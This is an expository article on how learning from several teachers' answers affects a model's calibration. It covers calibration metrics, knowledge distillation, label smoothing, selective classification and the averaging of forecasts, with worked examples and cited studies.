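# Does learning from several teachers' answers make a model's uncertainty better calibrated?

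## What calibration is and how a student learns from teachers

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a forecaster or model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time, should be correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. People who rely on a model need it to be well calibrated to know when to check an answer and when to act on it.

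Developers often train a "student" model on the answers of one or more "teachers", which may be larger models, several copies of one model, or people. When teachers disagree, their disagreement is evidence of how uncertain the answer is. A student might learn to be less confident on questions where its teachers disagreed, which would bring its confidence closer to its actual rate of success. Or it might learn to write fluent, confident answers that show no sign of the disagreement. Which of these happens depends on how the student is trained, and whether the student seems better calibrated also depends on where its uncertainty is measured.

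### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate the usual definition with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level of confidence, or in symbols

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is overconfident where it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident where it is right more often. No finite set of answers can establish that confidence matches accuracy at every value of p, so researchers summarise the mismatch in a single number. They calculate this number in several ways, which can give quite different results.

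For example, suppose a model takes a ten-question quiz. It answers five questions with confidence 0.9 and gets four right, then answers the other five with confidence 0.5 and gets three right.

The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adopts this measure from psychology. In the quiz, mean confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 7 out of 10, so the gap is zero. But the model was overconfident by 0.1 on the first five questions (0.9 confidence against 0.8 accuracy) and underconfident by 0.1 on the rest (0.5 against 0.6), and the two errors cancelled.

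Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the size of the mismatch, ignoring its sign:

ECE = Σ wₖ |qₖ − pₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all answers that fall in bin k, qₖ is the accuracy in that bin and pₖ is the mean confidence. For the quiz this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. Because ECE drops the sign, it does not show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough, as Michael and colleagues point out. The result also depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench*, where they use ten bins of equal width. With one bin for all ten answers, the ECE of the quiz falls to zero.

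The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ of each answer and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. In the quiz, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 2.10 and a score of 0.21. The measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything except what they thought. (His version adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.) The algebra shows why it works. If an answer is right with probability q and the model gives it confidence p, the expected score is

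q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and this is lowest exactly when p = q. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 on average if it gives 0.7 and 0.30 if it claims certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score mixes calibration with a second quality, discrimination: how reliably a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, separate the two with a model that attaches confidence 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* derives the standard way of splitting the score, shown here with the quiz:

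Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ) = 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.21

where ȳ is the overall accuracy.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) calls the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is the credit for sorting the answers into groups with different success rates, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. A model that gave 0.7 to all ten quiz answers would have no penalty and no credit, so it would also score 0.21. A calibrated model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones can therefore have the same Brier score as a miscalibrated model that partly can.

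Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. For the quiz, it is 13/21, or about 0.62.

### Hard targets, soft targets and the distillation loss

Training adjusts a model so that its probabilities move towards a target. A hard target treats a single answer as certain, and a soft target spreads the probability over several answers. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat". The hard target puts probability 1 on cat. A teacher model might give 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. A student that learns from those numbers also learns that this cat looks rather like a fox.

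The usual measure of distance from the target is the cross-entropy. For a target t and a student's probabilities s it is

H(t, s) = − Σ tₖ log sₖ,

summed over the possible answers. With a hard target only one term survives, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the target answer. That term is 0.36 when the student gives 0.7 and 0.01 when it gives 0.99, and it reaches zero only at certainty. A student with enough capacity to memorise its training questions can thus keep lowering its loss by raising its confidence, even after it answers all of them correctly. With a soft target the minimum lies elsewhere. If t is 0.7 and 0.3, a student that matches it has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while a student that puts 0.99 on the likelier answer has 1.39. Overconfidence now costs something.

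Training on several hard targets for the same question is equivalent to training on one soft target. If seven teachers give one answer and three give another, the average of the ten cross-entropies equals the cross-entropy with the soft target (0.7, 0.3), so the student minimises its loss by giving the two answers those probabilities. Guo and colleagues note that only the true distribution of the targets minimises the expected loss. Here the targets are the teachers' answers, so a student can match their distribution exactly and still be badly calibrated if answers that 70% of teachers give are right only half the time.

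Distillation is the training of a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form. Where the correct answer y is known, the student learns from it and from the teacher together. Fang and colleagues write the distillation loss as

L = H(y, s) + λ · KL(t ‖ s).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cross-entropy H(t, s) minus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student. It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. λ sets the teacher's weight relative to the known answer. Hinton and colleagues used an equivalent weighted average of two cross-entropies, and generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the known answers than on the teacher.

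They also softened the teacher's probabilities before the student learned from them. A network computes a raw score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" T above 1 flattens the probabilities: at T = 2, a teacher's 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. This makes small probabilities count during training. The student trains at the same raised temperature but returns to T = 1 afterwards, so the flattening does not by itself leave it less confident. With several teachers, the simplest soft target is the average of their probabilities, weighted equally or with weights that vary by question.

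A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts each token from those before it. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can match them token by token. Often only the teacher's text is available, and the student trains on that instead. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe such fine-tuning as classification at each position, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. Each token in the text serves as a hard target. If the teacher was unsure between two dates, the student can't learn this from the text unless the teacher stated the doubt or another answer to the same question gives the other date.

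### Three places where uncertainty can appear

An image classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. A language model has no single equivalent number. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for estimating a language model's confidence by their source: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence the model states in words.

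A language model generates text by sampling from its token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways to derive a confidence from them, including the probability of one decisive token and the probability of the whole answer, with or without a correction for length. However, these are probabilities of strings of text, and several strings can have the same meaning. If a model gives 0.4 to "In 1912", 0.3 to "1912" and 0.3 to "1915", its most likely string has a probability of 0.4, but the year 1912 has a total probability of 0.7.

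Sampling repeated answers and comparing their meanings avoids the problem of wording. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, with each token drawn at random according to its probability, and counts how often each meaning comes up. The shares estimate the model's answer distribution. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) draw 20 further answers and measure the model's confidence in a claim as the share that do not contradict it. If 6 of the 20 contradict the claim, the confidence is 0.7. The tokens must be drawn at random because a program that always picks the most probable token will usually repeat one answer, even if another was almost as probable. When a model writes out its reasoning first, token probabilities can instead overstate its confidence, since each run may end nearly certain of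 a date while different runs give different dates.

A user who asks once sees neither of these, only the words of one answer, which may state a confidence ("I am 90% sure", "probably"). Yona and colleagues measure a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give it from the text alone, and they call an answer faithful to the extent that its decisiveness matches the model's confidence in the claim. Nothing in the training described so far forces that match, because a student learns to write "probably", like any other token, where its teachers wrote it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe how models commonly give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, while each answer has no hedge or one that does not reflect the variation.

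### Ten teachers and one date

Suppose we ask ten teachers what year a bridge opened. Seven answer 1912 and three answer 1915. They may disagree because the question is ambiguous or because some of them do not know. Suppose also that on many questions of this kind, the majority is right seven times in ten and the minority the other three, so the share of teachers giving each answer happens to be well calibrated.

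This training could produce any of four students. The first answers "1912" seven times in ten and "1915" the other three, always without a hedge. The second always answers "1912", the third always answers "probably 1912", and the fourth always answers "between 1912 and 1915". The table adds a fifth student, which always answers "1913", the teachers' average to the nearest year. In the table, an unhedged answer counts as a claim of certainty, and "probably" counts as 70%.

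| The student's answer | Repeated answers | Share right | Confidence in the words | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" or "1915" | split 7 to 3 | 58% | 100% | 0.42 |
| "1912" | all the same | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| "Probably 1912" | all the same | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| "Between 1912 and 1915" | all the same | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "1913" | all the same | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The student that gives both dates has learned the split exactly, so its answer distribution is perfectly calibrated. But its wording is more overconfident than that of the student that always answers "1912", because three times in ten it states the less likely date just as flatly. This lowers its share of right answers to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A researcher who sampled many of its answers would find them well calibrated, but a user who asked once would not be told that the date was uncertain.

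An answer shows honest uncertainty when a reader can tell from that answer alone roughly how the student's training evidence divides between the rival answers. This asks for more than faithful uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues describe as a match between a model's output and its internal state, whether or not the output matches the outside world. The student that always answers "1912" may meet their standard, since its answers are consistent and its wording is firm, but the teachers' disagreement was lost in training. Honest uncertainty requires the student to retain that split through training and express it in the answer. Whether 70% was the right figure is a question of calibration.

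"Probably 1912" expresses doubt but leaves out the rival date. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, argue that one string of text can summarise a distribution of answers by giving the alternatives and their relative likelihood, as "probably 1912, but possibly 1915" does here. Repeated sampling would also misjudge a student that gives this fuller answer. All its answers would name 1912 as the most likely year, so counting how often they agree would put its confidence near 1 and make the hedge look unnecessary.

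A confident blend is an unhedged answer that merges or averages the answers of teachers who disagreed. If most teachers say 1912 and the rest say 1915, "1913" is the clearest example, because no teacher gave it and it is wrong whichever group is right. "Between 1912 and 1915" is harder to judge. It is true if either group is right, and a less specific answer can be a sensible response to doubt. Yona and colleagues tested an instruction to answer less specifically when unsure, and they count "either x or y" as an implicit expression of uncertainty. But "either 1912 or 1915" preserves the two competing dates. The range, stated as plain fact, includes 1913 and 1914, which no teacher proposed, omits that most teachers said 1912, and could be mistaken for the answer of a single source that knew the date only roughly. Its overconfidence gap is zero and its repeated answers agree, so neither measure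 detects the teachers' disagreement.

The unhedged "1912" also hides the disagreement, but it is one side's answer rather than a blend, so it is right as often as that side is. Comparing a date with the list of teachers' answers shows whether it is a blend or one side's answer. This comparison is harder for longer texts, because a student can combine one teacher's date with another teacher's account of why the bridge opened late. Every clause then comes from some teacher, even though no teacher gave the whole answer.

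## Label smoothing, which softens every answer by the same amount

Developers can soften a target without consulting any teacher. In label smoothing they take a hard target and move a fixed share of its probability, α, evenly onto all K possible answers. The new target for answer k is

tₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K,

where yₖ is 1 for the answer in the training data and 0 for every other answer. With four options and α = 0.1, the answer in the data gets 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 and the other three get 0.025 each. A picture labelled "cat" would have a target of 0.925 for cat and 0.025 each for fox, dog and rabbit, however foxlike the cat.

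A student that has memorised its training questions can no longer lower its loss by approaching certainty, because the loss is now lowest at 0.925. This is how smoothing reduces overconfidence. But it also acts on students that were not overconfident. Consider an ideal learner, which without smoothing would give every answer its true probability p. With smoothing it gives

(1 − α)p + α/K = p − α(p − 1/K).

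Where the true probability is 0.99, the learner now gives 0.916, so it is underconfident by 0.074. Where the true probability is 0.6, it gives 0.565. Its confidence stays the same only at 0.25, the level of a pure guess among four options. Label smoothing moves the same share off every hard target, but it lowers the learner's confidence most where the true probability is highest.

Whether label smoothing improves a real network's calibration depends on how overconfident the network was without it. Suppose a network would give every answer a confidence of 1, and smoothing lowers this to 0.925. If the network is right 90% of the time, its overconfidence shrinks from 0.10 to 0.025. If it is right 99% of the time, an overconfidence of 0.01 becomes an underconfidence of 0.065. Smoothing improves this network's calibration only if its accuracy is below about 96%.

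### Image recognition and translation

The networks of the late 2010s were overconfident enough to benefit from label smoothing. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained networks with and without smoothing and compared their ECE. They used α = 0.05 for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and α = 0.1 for both English-to-German translation and ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

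| Task | ECE, hard targets | ECE, smoothed targets | ECE, hard targets and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Temperature scaling, in the last column, is applied after training. A developer chooses a single temperature for all the network's answers to improve calibration (1.9 for CIFAR-100). This did slightly better than smoothing on all three tasks. If one number applied to every question can remove most of the error, then most of the error was general overconfidence, and correcting it does not require the network to learn anything about particular questions.

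Smoothing improved the translation model's ECE and its translations but worsened its log-likelihood, a proper score based on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Müller and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on this model and on one trained on hard targets, and the hard-target model had the better log-likelihood at every setting. Their ECE can miss this difference because it covers only the model's first choice. Log-likelihood also worsens when a model moves probability from plausible second choices to thousands of implausible tokens, as smoothed targets train it to do.

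### Smoothed teachers and their students

If smoothing removes information about second choices, a smoothed network should make a poor teacher. Müller and colleagues first noticed this with handwritten digits. A teacher trained on hard targets had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing was better, at 0.59%, but its student was worse, at 0.91%. (The first teacher also used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and the second did not, so smoothing was not the only difference.)

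Müller and colleagues argue that smoothing erases information about how each example resembles other classes, which is what makes distillation useful. A teacher trained on hard targets can give one handwritten 2 a small chance of being a 3 and another a small chance of being a 7. Smoothing trains the teacher to treat all wrong answers as equally unlikely for every 2. To measure how much information is lost, Müller and colleagues took 600 training pictures from two classes and estimated how much the difference between the network's two class scores revealed about which picture it had been given. Late in training, the estimate for the network trained with smoothing was only slightly above one bit, which is enough to identify the class and almost nothing else.

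Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion that smoothed teachers make worse students. With a smoothed teacher, a small student's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 71.8% on ImageNet, and a student's accuracy on a set of 200 bird species rose from 77.1% to 78.4%. They agreed that smoothing erases information, but argued that the lost detail mostly concerns classes that nobody confuses, such as poodles and fish. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, they argued that smoothing pushes the network's internal representations further apart, which makes the classes easier for a student to tell apart. However, the smoothed bird teacher was 1.6 points more accurate than the unsmoothed one, which could explain much of its student's gain.

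Differences in distillation temperature explain much of the disagreement. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, distilled the same ImageNet teachers at several temperatures. At T = 1, the small student scored 71.5% with the unsmoothed teacher and 71.6% with the smoothed one. At T = 2, it scored 71.3% and 68.4%. A higher temperature raises the teacher's probabilities for similar classes, so the student learns to represent a standard poodle more like a miniature one. This undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues had found helpful. Shen and colleagues distilled at T = 1, while Müller and colleagues trained their digit student in a way equivalent to using a high temperature.

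Temperature does not fully explain whether a smoothed teacher helps a student. In another of Müller and colleagues' experiments, on CIFAR-10, students learned from smoothed teachers at T = 1 and still did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels. In Chandrasegaran and colleagues' tests, a larger student did slightly better with the smoothed teacher even at T = 3. All these comparisons measured the students' accuracy, and none measured whether a smoothed teacher makes a student's confidence more or less reliable.

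Smoothing also distorts the information a teacher gives about how hard each picture is, and this second loss matters more for uncertainty. An ordinary teacher is more confident on some pictures than on others, which gives the student a measure of their difficulty. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, found that smoothing skews the distribution of the teacher's confidence in the right answer, and that students then gain less from that confidence. On CIFAR-100, smoothing raised their teacher's accuracy from 75.4% to 76.7%, while its student's fell from 76.0% to 75.0%.

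### Language models after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and written answers so that it does what users ask instead of just continuing their text. It can also damage calibration. Huang and colleagues tested open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models were visibly more overconfident, whichever training set their developers had used.

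They explain this as a problem of transfer, in which the model learns from one set of texts and then faces questions of another kind. An earlier mathematical bound links calibration on unfamiliar data to the diversity of a model's internal features, and other researchers had found that fine-tuning makes these features less diverse. The argument is plausible, but a bound only limits how large the error can be, so it does not establish that lost diversity caused the overconfidence in these models.

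Smoothing removed much of the error. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three sets of instructions, with α = 0.1 or none, and tested each on three multiple-choice benchmarks. ECE fell in all 27 comparisons, while accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. After training on one of the sets, Tulu 3, the MMLU results were:

| Model | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing |
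|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 |

The benefit was much smaller for the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion. Huang and colleagues trace this to the last step of the network, which turns an internal list of D numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary V. To be nearly certain of one token, a model has to give it a far higher score than all the others. The possible size of the scores grows with √D, so a narrow model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability as sharply. In their analysis the minimum entropy (the least uncertainty that the model can express) scales for large vocabularies as

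|V| · e^(−ρ√D),

where ρ depends on the size of the network's weights and internal values. It rises in proportion to the vocabulary and falls steeply as the model gets wider. Smoothing can only lower confidence, so a model that cannot become very overconfident has little to gain from it.

Gemma 2 2B does not fit this account well. It is narrow and has the largest vocabulary of the three models in the table, yet it was the most overconfident and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its scores. But a cap limits how far apart the scores can be, which should reduce confidence. Width and vocabulary size may well matter, but they alone do not predict which models smoothing will help.

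Instruction tuning also damages calibration in languages that are unlikely to appear in the training texts. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned similar models on instructions in widely used languages. They then tested the models on two benchmarks, one covering 29 languages and the other 42, each with the same questions in every language. Confidence often rose with little or no gain in accuracy. In Yoruba, which the training data did not include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

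Smoothing the training data reduced the average calibration error in these languages too. On the benchmark with 42 languages, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.051 before tuning, 0.317 after tuning on a set called OpenHermes, and 0.044 after the same tuning with smoothing. Accuracy after tuning was 37% with or without smoothing. On the other benchmark, smoothing lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.159 to 0.153 after the same tuning. Instruction tuning does not always harm calibration, since Mistral 7B's ECE on that benchmark fell from 0.150 before tuning to 0.132 after it. The Yoruba result suggests why smoothing often works even though it softens every answer by the same amount. Tuning had raised the model's confidence even on questions about which it had taught the model nothing, and lowering confidence on every answer can offset such a general rise.

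These results concern the probabilities that models give to the options of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing adds no hedged language to the training text, so it doesn't teach a model to write "probably". It also raises the targets of all incorrect tokens equally, however plausible they are. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1 each token other than the correct one gets a target of about 0.0000004. If the training text says that a bridge opened in 1912, a token that would change the year to 1915 gets the same target as one that would make the sentence nonsense.

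### Declining to answer when unsure

Many uses of a model's confidence depend more on how it ranks cases than on its exact values. For example, a system that reads medical scans might answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and send the other cases to a doctor. Researchers call this selective classification. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those questions. Lowering every confidence by a tenth would change the calibration but not the ranking, so with an adjusted threshold the system would send the same cases to the doctor.

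Smoothing worsens the ranking of answers by confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image networks that differed only in α. The smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors overall, but more errors among their highest-confidence answers. When the allowed risk on ImageNet was only 1%, the coverage of every smoothed network fell close to zero.

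In another test, they mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects, which the networks had not trained on, and accepted each network's most confident 10% of answers, about 9,100. The network trained on hard targets made 168 errors among these answers, compared with 470 with α = 0.1 and 905 with α = 0.3. The sketches accounted for most of the increase, so smoothing did the most harm on unfamiliar images, where a warning of possible error would have been most useful.

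This is puzzling at first, because smoothing keeps the confidences of the ideal learner described earlier in the same order. Its smoothed confidence, (1 − α)p + α/K, is always higher for a higher p. Xia and colleagues trace the problem to networks that have learned some kinds of question better than others. They calculate how much harder smoothing pushes down the score of the network's chosen answer than ordinary training does. The extra push is αq, where q is the true probability that the chosen answer is right. This leaves out a term that shifts all scores equally and so doesn't affect the probabilities.

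Suppose a network gives 0.9 to its answers on two questions, and the true chances of being right are 0.95 and 0.5. With α = 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.095 on the first answer and 0.05 on the second. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for the answer that is more likely to be right, and the less likely answer ends up ranked above it by confidence.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reach a similar result by rewriting the loss. Smoothing adds the term α(z_correct − z̄), where z_correct is the score of the correct answer and z̄ is the average score. This always pushes the correct answer's score down towards the average, which widens a wrong answer's lead when the wrong answer has the highest score. MaxSup instead pushes down whichever score is highest. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one network to 76.1%, against 75.9% with smoothing and 74.2% with neither. They judge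 overconfidence by the network's top answer and not by the usual calibration measures, so these accuracy figures don't show how far MaxSup would restore the order of confidence.

Xia and colleagues recommend a fix that needs no retraining, which is to divide a network's raw scores by their overall size and use the largest result as the measure of confidence. In a smoothed network, wrong answers tend to have larger raw scores than right answers with the same probability, because smoothing has lowered them less. The division therefore ranks these wrong answers lower. It greatly improved selective classification in smoothed networks and made little difference in others. The smoothed networks' scores evidently still contained information about which answers were doubtful that the usual confidence measure no longer reflected.

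Label smoothing can improve ECE and still harm selective classification. In terms of the Brier score, it can reduce both the penalty for miscalibration and the credit for separating good answers from bad ones. It is unclear whether smoothing also harms selective classification in language models. Huang and colleagues did not report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in either of their studies.

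### Which questions are hard

Label smoothing softens the target equally for a question that every expert can answer and one on which experts are split. A student may still learn from the training data which questions are hard, for instance because similar questions have conflicting answers, but the smoothing doesn't provide this information. Several teachers can provide it directly, because they may agree on some questions and disagree on others.

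Suppose a set of four-option questions is half easy and half hard. On the easy half, all ten teachers agree and are right. On the hard half, they split seven to three, and the majority is right 70% of the time. One student trains on the majority's answers, smoothed with α = 0.2, so its target for the majority's answer is always 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. The other trains on the teachers' average. If both match their targets on new questions of the same kinds, they compare as follows.

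| | Smoothed majority answer | Teachers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on easy questions | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Confidence on hard questions | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The two students have the same accuracy and ECE. The smoothed student's ECE is zero because its errors on the two kinds of question cancel within a single bin. But a user deciding which answers to check would get help only from the second student, whose confidence shows which half is hard.

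Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that real students can use such information. They built an artificial teacher that kept a real teacher's confidence in the right answer for each picture and spread the remainder evenly over the wrong ones, which amounts to label smoothing with a different α for every picture. On CIFAR-100, a student trained without any softening reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 73.9% with ordinary smoothing and 75.1% with the varying α. The full teacher, which also distinguished between wrong answers, brought its student to 75.9%. On ImageNet, varying α gained less than 0.2 points over ordinary smoothing. These experiments again measured accuracy, and the softening came from one teacher's uncertainty, not from disagreement among several.

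Some evidence suggests that disagreement between language models also indicates which questions are hard. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another's answers to decide which answers to withhold. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy at nearly every level of coverage than using the answering model's own entropy. One pair combined Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so part of the advantage may come from the larger model's greater knowledge. The method also runs the second model on each new question, which is easier than training a student to predict the disagreement on its own.

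Disagreement is useful in this way only if it is greater on questions that the teachers tend to get wrong. If the teachers share a mistake, their average will be confident and wrong. If a student of several teachers has a lower ECE than a student of one, that may be only because its targets were softer. Label smoothing is the natural control, since it can make targets equally soft without any information from the teachers' disagreement.

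## When the average of several teachers is calibrated

The simplest soft target from several teachers is the ordinary average of their probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. A student that reproduces this average exactly also reproduces its errors, including any miscalibration.

Averaging lowers confidence relative to accuracy whenever the teachers differ. This improves calibration if the teachers are overconfident and worsens it if they are already calibrated. The size of the effect depends on how much they differ.

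### What averaging does to confidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out the effect for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that a teacher gives to "yes", and let y be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their measure, the deviation from calibration or DC, is

DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over questions. The first term is the Brier score. The second is the Brier score the teacher should expect if its own probabilities are correct. A teacher that scores worse than it should expect has a positive DC and is overconfident.

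DC is a weighted version of the overconfidence gap, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If c is the teacher's confidence in the answer it thinks is more likely, and a is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then DC is the average of (2c − 1)(c − a). The weight, 2c − 1, is larger for more confident answers and zero for answers at 50%. Like the overconfidence gap, DC is zero for a calibrated teacher, but it can also be zero for an uncalibrated one if overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

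Now take several teachers with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and let p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ be their average. Because y is always 0 or 1, y² equals y, and DC expands to E[y − 2yp − p + 2p²]. Averaging the teachers' probabilities simply averages every term except the square, for which

p̄² = Σ wᵢpᵢ² − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ)².

Putting this into the formula gives Rahaman and Thiery's identity:

DC(p̄) = Σ wᵢ DC(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

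The average's DC is the teachers' mean DC minus a weighted mean squared difference between them. The double sum counts each pair twice, so for two equally weighted teachers the reduction is half their mean squared difference. The reduction is never negative and grows as the teachers differ more. Half of it comes from lower confidence, which raises the average's expected Brier score. The other half comes from better predictions, which lower its actual Brier score by the same amount.

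### Two teachers with separate or shared evidence

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each of two teachers sees a signal that points to the right answer 80% of the time. If the signals' errors are independent, both signals point to the right answer on 64% of questions and to the wrong answer on 4%. So when the teachers agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 ≈ 94% of the time. They disagree on the remaining 32% of questions, where their average of 0.5 is correct.

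If two calibrated teachers each report 0.8, their average when they agree is also 0.8, although the answer is right 94% of the time. If both are overconfident and report 0.95 instead, their average when they agree is 0.95, which is nearly calibrated. But if the overconfident teachers both received the same signal, they always agree, so their average is always 0.95 even though the answer is right only 80% of the time.

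| Teachers | Average when they agree | Share right when they agree | Teachers' mean DC | Reduction | DC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals, both say 0.8 | 0.80 | 94% | 0 | 0.058 | −0.058 |
| Separate signals, both say 0.95 | 0.95 | 94% | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
| Same signal, both say 0.95 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 |

The honest teachers' average is miscalibrated only on the questions where they agree. Their disagreements elsewhere show that they rely on separate evidence, so when both report 0.8, their agreement is stronger evidence than either report alone, but the average is still 0.8.

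The average is calibrated only if the teachers' overconfidence matches the reduction that averaging brings. This requires the right number of overconfident teachers whose errors are at least partly separate. For example, adding a third teacher with its own signal, also reporting 0.95, would move the average's DC from 0.005 to −0.038. With K equally weighted teachers of the same kind, the reduction is (1 − 1/K) times the mean squared difference between any two, so it grows quickly at first and then levels off as K increases.

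The identity also covers teachers that give an answer without a probability, if we treat each answer as a claim of certainty. The average is then the share of votes for each answer. For any number of options, its DC is zero when two randomly drawn votes (possibly the same vote twice) agree as often as one randomly drawn vote is right. In the bridge example, two random votes agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and a random teacher is also right 58% of the time. If the majority were right on only half of such questions, a random teacher would be right 50% of the time, so the vote shares would be overconfident.

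### Why calibrated teachers give an underconfident average

If every teacher has a DC of zero and the teachers ever differ, the identity implies that the average's DC is negative. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) proves a stronger result, that an average of calibrated forecasts with fixed weights is never calibrated unless the forecasts are always identical. Such an average is underconfident, meaning it stays closer to the overall base rate than the evidence in it warrants.

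Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, assumes less about the forecasters, only that each one's average score matches the score its own forecasts imply. For a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score, Krüger proves that the pool is then underconfident by twice the forecasters' average disagreement. Krüger traces the broader finding to Hora (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010).

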